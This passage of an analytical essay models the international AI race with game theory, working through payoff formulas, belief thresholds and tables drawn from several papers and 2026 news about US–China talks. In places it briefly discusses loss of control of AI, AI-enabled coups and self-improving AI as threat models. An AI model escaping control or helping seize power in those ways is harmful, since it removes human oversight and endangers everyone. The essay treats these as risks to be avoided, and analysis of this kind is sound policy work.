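T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4) = 0.204

P = 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.175

S = 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.6 = −0.308

A state loses 0.296 by breaking the joint pause and 0.133 by pausing alone, so q* = 0.133 / 0.429 = 0.31.

If a safe win becomes twice as valuable and the catastrophe stays as bad as before, C falls to 2 because it is measured relative to the win. The losses become 0.050 and 0.188, and q* rises to 0.79. If the value of winning doubles again, C is 1, T is 0.57 and R is still 0.5, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and they expect the perceived cost of losing control to keep rising. By the same formulas, a rising estimate of the prize would undo the effect of that increase.

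The required cost also depends on how much better winning is than losing. When the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the two limits fall from 1.59 to 0.81 and from 8.86 to 5.9.

### When the prize cancels out

So far the harm has stayed fixed while the prize grew. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a disaster takes away the prize, so a larger prize also makes a disaster worse. Development teams in this model race over many rounds. Safe teams pay for precautions, while unsafe teams skip them and move s times as fast but risk a disaster that takes everything they have earned. Teams share income from AI products in each round, and the first to finish wins a large final prize, which teams of equal speed split.

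Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so a team that is 1.5 times as fast gets 1.5 times as much from the same prize, having collected it in two thirds of the time. If the prize is so large that the income in each round hardly matters, their payoffs reduce to simple fractions of it. Let k be the probability of avoiding disaster multiplied by s. Measured in units of the prize, spread over the rounds that a safe team needs,

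R = 1/2, T = k, P = k/2, S = 0

The size of the prize multiplies all four payoffs and cancels out of the threshold:

q* = (k/2) / ((1/2 − k) + k/2) = k / (1 − k)

Restraint is risk dominant when k is below one third, which requires a disaster probability above 1 − 1/(3s), the condition Han and colleagues report. If the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the probability must be above 0.78. At a probability of 0.9, k is 0.15 and q* is 0.18. At 0.7, k is 0.45 and q* is 0.82. At 0.6, k is 0.6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

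At the same speed, both teams are better off under joint safety whenever the disaster probability is above 0.33. Han and colleagues call the range from 0.33 to 0.78 the dilemma zone, because teams that copy whoever is doing best end up racing even though they would all do better under joint safety. By the formula for q*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and a stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.78. In the stag hunt, each team must be more than 50 percent sure that the other will choose safety for safety to be its better choice.

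The prize cancels only once it is very large, and the road there leads upward. In their main example, precautions cost 1 per round and the market pays 4 per round. If nobody detects unsafe work, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When the teams differ, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. The unsafe earnings still have to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. With z for the prize per round, safe play is risk dominant if

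0.5z + 1.6 > (1 − disaster probability) × (2.25z + 4.4)

The table solves this for several prizes. The last column gives the belief threshold if the disaster probability is 0.7.

| Prize per round (z) | R | Disaster probability needed for restraint to be risk dominant | q* at a disaster probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
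| 100 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

When there is no prize, a team facing a 70 percent chance of disaster can restrain without trusting its rival at all. A prize of 100 per round makes the payoff from joint restraint fifty times as large, but each team then needs to be 81 percent sure that the other will restrain. The prize raises the loss from breaking joint restraint from 0.28 to 5.28, but it raises the loss from restraining alone from nothing to 22.5, because a lone restrainer never gets any of the prize.

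A large prize also weakens monitoring and retaliation, which would otherwise help. If an outsider catches an unsafe team in Han and colleagues' model, the team loses its income for that round but can still win the final prize, so detection has almost no effect when the prize is most of what a team stands to gain. Some teams in the model retaliate by starting out safe and then copying whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a long race for a small prize with no detection, this conditional strategy is risk dominant once the disaster probability exceeds 0.25. In a race for a large prize, the threshold is 0.78, the same as for unconditional safety, because retaliation comes too late to stop the faster team from winning. The result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues' repeated game because a one-round advantage there slightly improves a country's chance of being first, while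 here it decides the race.

Han and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster harms the safe team as well. The condition for a large prize doesn't change, because a team that has lost the race has little left to lose. The condition gets harder to meet with more teams. With five teams and the same speed, the disaster probability must exceed 0.94.

Probabilities like these are far above the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues use. At 15 percent, with the unsafe team 1.5 times as fast, both teams in Han and colleagues' model would do better if both raced than if both played safe. That's partly because a disaster in this model can wipe out a team's earnings but can't kill anyone. The model is therefore a fair description of companies risking their own fortunes, but it probably understates the case for restraint where a race could end in a catastrophe whose harm can't be measured in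 money.

### Racing toward a bad bet

If the prize is large enough, sides may race even though they expect to be worse off for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which developers deploy AGI early even though its expected value, including the risks, is negative. When the winner takes almost the whole prize, waiting for safer technology is nearly worthless because a rival may win in the meantime. Sharing enough of the prize eliminates this region. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety will race beyond a critical market size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends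 on whether the market exceeds that critical size.

Governments might accept the same kind of bet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, that tolerance grows with the prize. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does as long as the harm, c, is below (0.5 − x)(A − B). With x = 0.3, that limit is 8 for the starting prizes, 16 when they double and 24 when they triple. A country that would refuse a harm of 20 for the starting or doubled prizes would accept it for the tripled ones.

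In Root's opening model, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, the prospect of higher growth isn't enough to prevent mutual sabotage. He then adds powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes cooperation harder. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it helps cooperation in Skyrms's example and in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. Sabotage is more hostile than racing, so his game differs somewhat from the base example, but in both, the wealthiest outcome is possible from the start, and either side would put itself at a disadvantage by choosing the restraint it requires.

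### More to lose and more to fight over

Scholars of war debated whether wealth promotes peace long before anyone applied the argument to AI. Wealth makes a society more valuable to capture, but it may also make people less willing to fight, because those with good jobs and full shops have more to lose. Economists call what a fighter gives up the opportunity cost of fighting.

*Civil War*, a research survey by Blattman and Miguel (2009), notes that poverty makes soldiering more attractive relative to work but also leaves less to fight over. In standard models, greater national wealth leads the two sides to put more effort into fighting and less into production. The survey credits the political scientist James Fearon with observing that the two effects of poverty can cancel out. For example, if a state gets all its revenue by taxing its citizens' incomes, the level of income may have no effect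 on how much conflict there is. *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a project summary from iiG, a research program at Oxford, makes the same point about a whole family of models in which higher income raises both the return to seizing wealth and the cost of trying. It adds that in models where wars start because bargaining fails, a bigger prize simply increases the incentive to fight.

A contest model, the standard tool in this field, shows how a prize drives spending. Two sides spend G₁ and G₂ on weapons, and side 1 wins a prize V with probability G₁ / (G₁ + G₂). This version carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. Side 1 chooses its spending to maximize

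V × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

Side 1 gains from spending another dollar on weapons until V × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1. Side 2 faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount G, and the condition becomes V / (4G) = 1, or G = V/4. Each side spends 25 when the prize is 100 and 250 when it is 1,000. Together they spend half the prize, whatever its size. In Blattman and Miguel's more general formula, a parameter m measures how much an advantage in weapons counts, and each side spends mV/4. When m is 2, their combined spending equals the whole prize.

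The two sides could agree to spend nothing and split the prize, which gives each V/2 instead of the V/4 it keeps after fighting. Both the gain from agreement and the temptation to break it grow with V, since a side that buys a few weapons while its rival has none wins nearly all of V for almost nothing. With T = V, R = V/2, P = V/4 and S = 0, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma for a prize of any size. To bring it closer to an AI race, suppose that any arming carries a 60 percent chance of destroying the whole prize. T then falls to 0.4V and P to 0.1V, and the game becomes a stag hunt with q* = 0.1V / (0.1V + 0.1V) = 0.5, which again does not depend on V.

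Weapons spending in this model is pure waste, while much of what companies and countries spend on an AI race buys useful technology. A joint race is therefore less wasteful than the model suggests. But this doesn't help restraint, because it raises P and with it the lone restrainer's loss.

The historical record supports the hopeful view more than these models do. Blattman and Miguel call the link between low income and civil war one of the most robust findings in the field, and countries near the bottom of the world income distribution have several times as many wars as those in the top quarter. If the two effects of wealth canceled exactly, there would be no such pattern. But Blattman and Miguel warn that the pattern doesn't prove poverty causes war, since war also makes countries poor. Civil wars are also fights between a government and rebels, often in weak states, which makes them quite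 different from a rivalry between two great powers or two wealthy companies.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, offer a possible explanation. They find that how little people give up by fighting explains why civil wars tend to follow bad economic shocks, but not why poor countries have more of them. Someone in a permanently poor country gives up little by fighting but also wins little. In a temporary slump, people give up little for the moment, but the spoils are nearly as valuable as ever because they include all the better years to come. They add that the danger grows when neither side knows exactly how bad the other thinks things are, because each then has more reason to fear an attack.

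The timing of income affects whether an attack pays. In a simple example, two groups each earn 1 this year, and each group's future income is worth 10. An attack costs the attacker this year's income and gives it a 55 percent chance of holding both groups' future income and a 45 percent chance of losing its own. The expected gain is 0.55 × 20 − 10 = 1, which equals the cost. If both groups become permanently twice as rich, the gain and the cost both double to 2, so the attack is no more attractive than before. If a slump halves this year's income but doesn't change future income, the attack costs 0.5 and still gains 1, so it pays.

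Expected abundance from AI, like the slump, raises the gain from attacking relative to its cost. If the groups foresee a tenfold increase in future income, the expected gain rises to 10, while the cost stays at 1 because it depends on this year's income. In a world already rich from AI, both would be higher, and the two increases might cancel out. But companies and governments have to choose between restraint and racing before then, while the abundance is still mostly a forecast.

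## The case that the danger of racing decides, whatever the abundance

Abraham and colleagues model the danger of racing as something each side weighs against the prize. A third group of writers starts from the danger and argues that if racing is likely enough to ruin the racer, restraint is in each side's own interest and the size of the prize hardly matters. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that are all dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to beat its enemies to it. Nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so the other cities' hurry is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

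### How the reasons for racing count against it

The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make the race extremely dangerous for the state that enters it.

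The first danger is war. An AI that could disable China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent would threaten those states' survival, so they would have reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, and they might hope to keep the attack limited. The United States could race without much risk of this only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals expected to win. But if the rivals don't understand, there is no need to race them. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. And rivals who expect to win must be so close behind that nobody has time for precautions. Espionage doesn't remove the danger, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal the technology and have more reason to attack if they can't.

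The second danger is loss of control. For one state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI must improve too fast for anyone else to catch up, which also leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI that could defeat every other army could defeat its developer's too. The third danger is a coup, which could happen even if the developer keeps control of the AI. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so seizing power would become far easier.

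*Against racing to AGI* adds two dangers. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more power to AI systems that each do what they are told. The five dangers it lists rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If five independent dangers each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23 percent.

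Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their printed payoff table gives 2 to a side that cooperates alone and 0 to a side that defects alone, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did. That contradicts their text, so the two numbers were probably swapped. Switching them back gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a belief threshold of 1 / (8 + 1) = 0.11.

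Another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To prefer restraint, it would have to put the chance of China's building below 10 percent, which makes q* 0.90. Wealth plays no part in either example. The second threshold is higher because this example treats domination by a rival as being as bad as the worst accident, whereas in the table a side that restrains alone does only slightly worse than a side in a joint race.

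### The chance of doom and the size of the prize

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds a prize to this picture. It responds to Hunter Ash, an online commentator who argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. Ash wrote that, in the view of people worried about AI safety, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate afterward. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

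In the post's model, joint restraint is a pause worth 0 to both sides. The first side to build superintelligence gains W if it keeps control, and the other side loses W. With probability p the winner loses control, and both sides get the doom payoff, a loss of |D|. If both sides race, each has an even chance of being first, so the gain and loss of W average out to zero. The payoffs are

R = 0

T = (1 − p)W − p|D|

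P = −p|D|

S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|

R exceeds T when p|D| is larger than (1 − p)W. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 50 percent, as Ash said. If doom is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. The post stops there, having shown that an agreement to pause can be an equilibrium. Its payoffs also give a belief threshold:

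R − T = p|D| − (1 − p)W

P − S = (1 − p)W

q* = (1 − p)W / (p|D|)

| Chance of doom (p) | q* if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good | q* if doom is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Restraint becomes risk dominant at about 18 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and at about 2 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

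The post notes that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad losing the race is, so the fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It can still raise the threshold, q*. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad and has a 20 percent chance of happening, the lone restrainer's loss doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 while the loss from breaking restraint stays at 1. This raises q* from 0.44 to 0.62.

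A bigger prize also raises the threshold. At a 20 percent chance of doom, with W = 1 and |D| = 9, q* is 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44. If W doubles and |D| stays the same, q* rises to 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89. Once W exceeds 2.25, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

A pause worth nothing is the least favorable case for the abundance argument, because none of the new wealth reaches R. Suppose instead that joint restraint means developing AI safely and splitting the prize later, so that R = W/2. Then

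q* = (1 − p)W / (p|D| + W/2)

With the same numbers, the threshold starts at 0.8 / 2.3 = 0.35 and rises to 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57 when the prize doubles. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize reaches six times its starting value. Sharing the wealth slows the threshold's rise but does not reverse it.

These results limit the claim in *The Manhattan Trap* that the required probability of the rival's cooperation falls as the gap in value between joint cooperation and joint defection widens. The claim is true if the gap widens because racing becomes more dangerous, since a larger |D| lowers T, P and S by the same amount and increases only the loss from breaking restraint. It doesn't always hold when the gap widens because of greater wealth. When the prize doubles in the version with a shared prize, the gap between R and P widens from 2.3 to 2.8, yet the required probability rises from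 0.35 to 0.57.

### When the harm grows with the prize

Roussel and colleagues measure the harm, C, relative to a safe win, so a larger prize lowers it. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, with technological uncertainty again at 0.1, a joint pause is an equilibrium when C is above 1.59. Their payoffs also show when it is risk dominant:

R + S = 0.682 − 0.123C

T + P = 1.120 − 0.273C

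The first sum is larger when 0.15C exceeds 0.4375, which means C is above 2.92. So if C starts at 4 and the harm stays the same, restraint stops being risk dominant once the prize has grown by 37 percent.

| Starting point | q* at the start | Prize doubles, harm fixed | Prize and harm both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's model, pause worth nothing | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| The post's model, prize shared later | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
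| Roussel and colleagues, C = 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The size of the effect depends on how well states can predict who will win. If the uncertainty setting doubles to 0.2, cutting corners does less to improve a state's odds, and pausing is better at C = 4 whatever the rival does. Doubling the prize then raises q* from zero to only 0.06, though doubling it again raises q* to 0.70.

A gap in ability matters too. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of races in which both sides took the same precautions. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, this front-runner does better by pausing whatever its rival does. The state behind does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The danger is enough to make only the front-runner pause, and a bigger prize makes the other state harder to persuade.

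So if the harm grows in proportion to the prize, the threshold stays the same, and if the harm is fixed, the threshold rises. For abundance to lower the threshold, a catastrophe has to destroy wealth that neither side could have won from the other. Suppose advanced AI brings each side an additional gain G, such as cures for diseases, whoever builds it first, and that joint restraint at a safe pace brings the same gain. A catastrophe would destroy it. R rises by G, while T, P and S rise by only (1 − p)G. In the post's model, the threshold is then

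q* = (1 − p)W / (p(|D| + G))

With a 20 percent chance of doom, W = 1 and |D| = 9, raising G from 0 to 9 halves the threshold from 0.44 to 0.22. The abundance argument is strongest here because each side has more to lose from an accident but no more to gain from winning. If W grows with G, however, each unit added to W cancels nine units of G.

Under an indefinite pause, adding G = 1 raises T but not R, and the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.80. Under joint development at a safe pace, the same G lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.40.

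The dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* differ in how much of the abundance they would destroy. An AI that escaped control and killed everyone would destroy all of it. A war between great powers could destroy a large part, including what the winner hoped to gain. A coup by the people in charge of the AI might leave the wealth intact but in fewer hands, and the plotters might not consider that a harm. Greater abundance therefore adds more to the fear of losing control than to the fear of a coup.

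How bad doom is relative to winning is also a matter of judgment. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that the winner's prize could be at least as large as the loss from doom, since winning might mean using the universe's resources according to the winner's values. The reader added that, for an individual leader, fast progress could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If so, |D| is no longer many times W, and the chance of doom needed for a stag hunt rises back toward Ash's 50 percent. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

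### When a rival is already racing

Whether the danger gives a side enough reason to hold back also depends on how much its own racing adds to the danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers the choice of whether to start a process in which AI systems design better AI systems. A side that starts gets a benefit of 1 and causes equal expected damage to both sides. If neither starts, both get 0.

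Suppose first that two such processes cause twice as much expected damage as one. If the damage from one process is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3/2, starting a process hurts the side that starts it more than it helps, so each side should hold back whatever the other does.

Conitzer then assumes the opposite extreme, in which such processes either always end in disaster or never do, so a second one adds no risk. At an expected damage of 3/2, the game becomes a stag hunt, with T and P both at −1/2 and S at −3/2, so q* = 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. He compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living alone. But if the neighbor is lighting candles anyway, a tenant's own candles won't change whether the house burns, so the tenant may as well enjoy some too.

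He thinks the truth probably lies between the two. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, P falls to −1.25, the lone restrainer's loss shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and q* is 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.33. Restraint requires less trust when a second racer adds more to the danger. He suggests that the tenants might end up with candles everywhere because they are used to lighting small, safe ones and the shop now sells only large ones. AI developers might likewise carry on with dangerous projects because everyone expects them to.

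*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the main objection to the argument from danger. In its model, the first developer to deploy and the one that follows suffer equally if the AI is unsafe. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, so even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where holding fire preserves the status quo, whereas a side that waits in an AI race can still die in its rival's accident.

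The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model, where the expected damage, p|D|, lowers both P and S and so drops out of the lone restrainer's loss. But it remains in R − T, because neither side suffers the damage if both hold back. The objection therefore applies to a side that assumes its rival will race. The preemption paper makes this assumption explicitly by modeling a race already under way. If q is zero, it falls short of any threshold above zero. A side that gives its rival some chance of restraint still has reason to care how bad the catastrophe would be.

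The preemption paper also describes a "saviour's trap", in which a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason gets stronger the worse the catastrophe would be. In the post's model, suppose each side puts the chance of doom at 15 percent if it wins and 25 percent if its rival wins. The average is still 20 percent, but T is now −0.5, P is −1.75 and S is −3, so q* = 1.25 / (0.5 + 1.25) = 0.71 instead of 0.44. Two sides that fear the same disaster can therefore need much more trust in each other if each thinks it is the safer developer.

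*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, since the rival may conclude that restraint has failed and that it must hurry to avoid domination. A state that holds back can also use diplomacy or deterrence to influence the rival. In the game, q therefore depends partly on what each side does beforehand. The paper, from 2025, also denied that the United States and China were in a race to AGI, pointing to low government investment and the free movement of researchers.

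### Whether leaders see the danger

These thresholds depend on p and |D| as the decision-makers see them. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent has a threshold of 0.44. At 15 percent the threshold is 0.63, and below 10 percent no amount of trust is enough. The two sides can also disagree about the chance of doom. If one leader puts it at 20 percent and the other at 12 percent, their thresholds are 0.44 and 0.81. These add up to 1.25, which is more than 1, so racing is risk dominant even though one side's threshold is below one half.

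Roussel and colleagues cite several signs that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Over 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls, 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Governments responded by holding a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration about the risks, and then by setting up national safety institutes.

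This shows that many people are worried, but not that heads of government are worried enough to give up a lead. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the company leaders Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. At exactly 10 percent, restraint is barely an equilibrium if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, a side needs to be only 9 percent sure that its rival will hold back. How bad they think doom would be matters more here than the probability, but they have given a figure only for the probability.

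The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In mid-September, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both presidents seemed uninterested in the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. Trump had just written that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and China's foreign ministry had called the American debate "fear-mongering". Yet AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were warning about. When the two presidents met on September 24, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

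By November, after another meeting with Xi, Trump was saying that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) recounts in *Trump on superintelligence*. Four days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

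Leaders who came to see the danger clearly might still not restrain themselves, because they would probably see the prize more clearly too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against treaties in 2024 on the grounds that if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also realize that economic and military predominance was at stake. In the post's model, the threshold falls from 1.00 to 0.44 when a leader's estimate of doom rises from 10 to 20 percent, but only to 0.89 if the leader also comes to think the prize is twice as large. Some Chinese developers already seem to think about the prize this way. In the same month as the *Qiushi* warning, jacquesthibs noted that the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

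## How much of the abundance a lone racer keeps

Existing models differ on how much a lone racer ends up with. Han and colleagues give the winner the whole prize, the RAND model gives the second-place country 60 when the winner gets 100, and Drexler assumes a successful grab captures 90 percent. A simple model that treats the captured share as a variable shows how small it has to be before abundance can make restraint the safer choice.

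### Dividing the abundance

If both sides restrain, meaning they develop AI at a safe pace, each gets half of the shared abundance, Y. If only one side races, it gets a share θ of Y and the other side gets the rest. If both race, each has an even chance of getting θ.

Suppose first that racing carries no risk and no cost. Then R = Y/2, T = θY and S = (1 − θ)Y, while P is an even chance of θY or (1 − θ)Y. If θ exceeds one half, T exceeds R. P also exceeds S, because a lone restrainer always gets the smaller share, while a side in a joint race gets it only half the time. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, however large Y is.

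This holds even if each side values extra wealth less as it gets richer. As long as a side prefers more to less, it prefers θY to Y/2. Drexler's argument makes the difference feel small, but when racing is free and safe, even a small gain is worth taking. Under those conditions, abundance alone never makes joint restraint an equilibrium.

A fixed cost of racing deters a lone racer only until Y grows large enough to outweigh it. If racing costs 10 and θ is 0.6, a lone racer gains 0.1 × Y − 10 compared with joint restraint, which is positive once Y exceeds 100.

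A risk of catastrophe does better, because a catastrophe takes the abundance too. Suppose any race ends in catastrophe with probability r, which leaves nothing of Y and costs each side a further d, its existing wealth and whatever else it values. If value is proportional to wealth, the payoffs are

R = Y/2

T = (1 − r)θY − rd

P = (1 − r)Y/2 − rd

S = (1 − r)(1 − θ)Y − rd

and the two losses are

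R − T = Y/2 − (1 − r)θY + rd

P − S = (1 − r)(2θ − 1)Y/2

When the two are added, θ cancels and r(Y + 2d)/2 remains. Dividing P − S by this sum gives the belief threshold:

q* = (1 − r)(2θ − 1)Y / (r(Y + 2d))

The term 2θ − 1 is the winner's share minus the loser's. For example, if Y = 100, d = 50, r = 0.2 and θ = 0.6, then R = 50, T = 38, P = 30 and S = 22. A side loses R − T = 12 by breaking joint restraint and P − S = 8 by restraining while the other races, so q* = 8/(12 + 8) = 0.40, matching the formula.

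Greater abundance raises this threshold. When Y is small, a side that races mostly risks what it already has, and d is a strong reason not to race. As Y grows, d matters less, and q* rises toward (1 − r)(2θ − 1)/r. The table keeps r at 0.2 and d at 50.

| Captured share (θ) | q* at Y = 10 | q* at Y = 100 | q* at Y = 1,000 | Limit as Y grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
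| 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.00 | none | none |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | none | none | none |

"None" means the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent risk, restraint stays risk dominant at every level of wealth only if (0.8/0.2)(2θ − 1) ≤ 1/2, or θ ≤ 0.5625. A lone racer would then be at most about 29 percent richer than the side that held back. For a risk of r, the condition is θ ≤ 1/2 + r/(4(1 − r)).

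| Catastrophe risk (r) | Largest θ at which restraint is risk dominant at any Y | Largest θ at which the game is a stag hunt at any Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.513 | 0.526 |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 1.000 |

These limits are demanding. Unless racing carries about a 50% risk of disaster, the two sides must end up nearly equal even when one cheats.

Abundance lowers the threshold if it also lowers θ. Suppose 900 of new wealth is added to the example with Y = 100 and θ = 0.6. If a lone racer also gets 60 percent of the addition, q* rises from 0.40 to 0.73 and restraint becomes quite risky. If the addition reaches both sides equally whoever wins, like the disease cures considered earlier, the lone racer gets 510 of the 1,000 total, so θ falls to 0.51. The lone restrainer's loss is still 8, but the two losses now add up to 110, so q* falls to 8/110 = 0.07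 and restraint becomes very safe.

### Would the winner dominate?

The strongest case for a θ close to 1 starts with AI that can do AI research. A developer with slightly better AI would improve it slightly faster, so a small lead could compound into a large one. An economy and laboratories run by such AI could then outproduce everyone else's, and the leader could turn that superiority into the decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, leaving the loser with whatever the winner chose to give it.

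Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, add a reason why this race may be harsher than most arms races. Once two countries can destroy each other, one more warhead is worth little, so they can stop racing. But a country that has almost built its first warhead still has almost nothing, so the last step is worth more than all the earlier ones. Stafford and Trager think the race to transformative AI is closer to the race for the first bomb, although AI also brings benefits along the way.

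In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept a decisive advantage for the sake of argument but give reasons to doubt it. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead, not on reaching a particular level of capability first. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. A large lead is hard to build if each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, especially since followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. Followers can also steal from the leader, and most observers rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale whose top level can stop a determined state. The attacks on data centers that Katzke and Futerman warn about could also shrink the lead.

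These obstacles might not matter if AI systems improved their successors so fast that a lead of weeks became enormous. But as Katzke and Futerman also argue, such speed makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody holds the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to have settled the question. More efficient algorithms might avoid the diminishing returns, and AI might make laboratories much harder to steal from.

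Not all of these reasons lower θ in the sense that matters for restraint. Theft and imitation spread the wealth, so they lower T and raise S. Sabotage and war lower T by destroying wealth, which doesn't make a lone restrainer any richer. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables, doubts about dominance cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff from joint restraint at that stage. A side sure of its rival's restraint is then indifferent between racing and restraint. Restraint becomes strictly better only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add their argument about the benefits of cooperation.

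The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that the winner could not dominate a nuclear power. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of steps to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, against an enemy free to add decoys and hide weapons. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in years earlier. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, and the side that cares more can bid higher. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure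 against invasion.

If Fearon is right, a lone restrainer with nuclear weapons keeps its territory and its government. That rules out the worst values of S, such as the −100 in Drexler's payoff table, but it doesn't give the restrainer a share of the new wealth. North Korea is safe from invasion but has hardly shared in its neighbors' growth. θ depends on whether the winner can keep what it makes, as well as on whether it can take what the loser already has.

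Leaders' beliefs also matter, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. A government convinced that the winner takes everything will act as if θ were close to 1, even if Fearon's analysis is correct.

### How far behind the followers are

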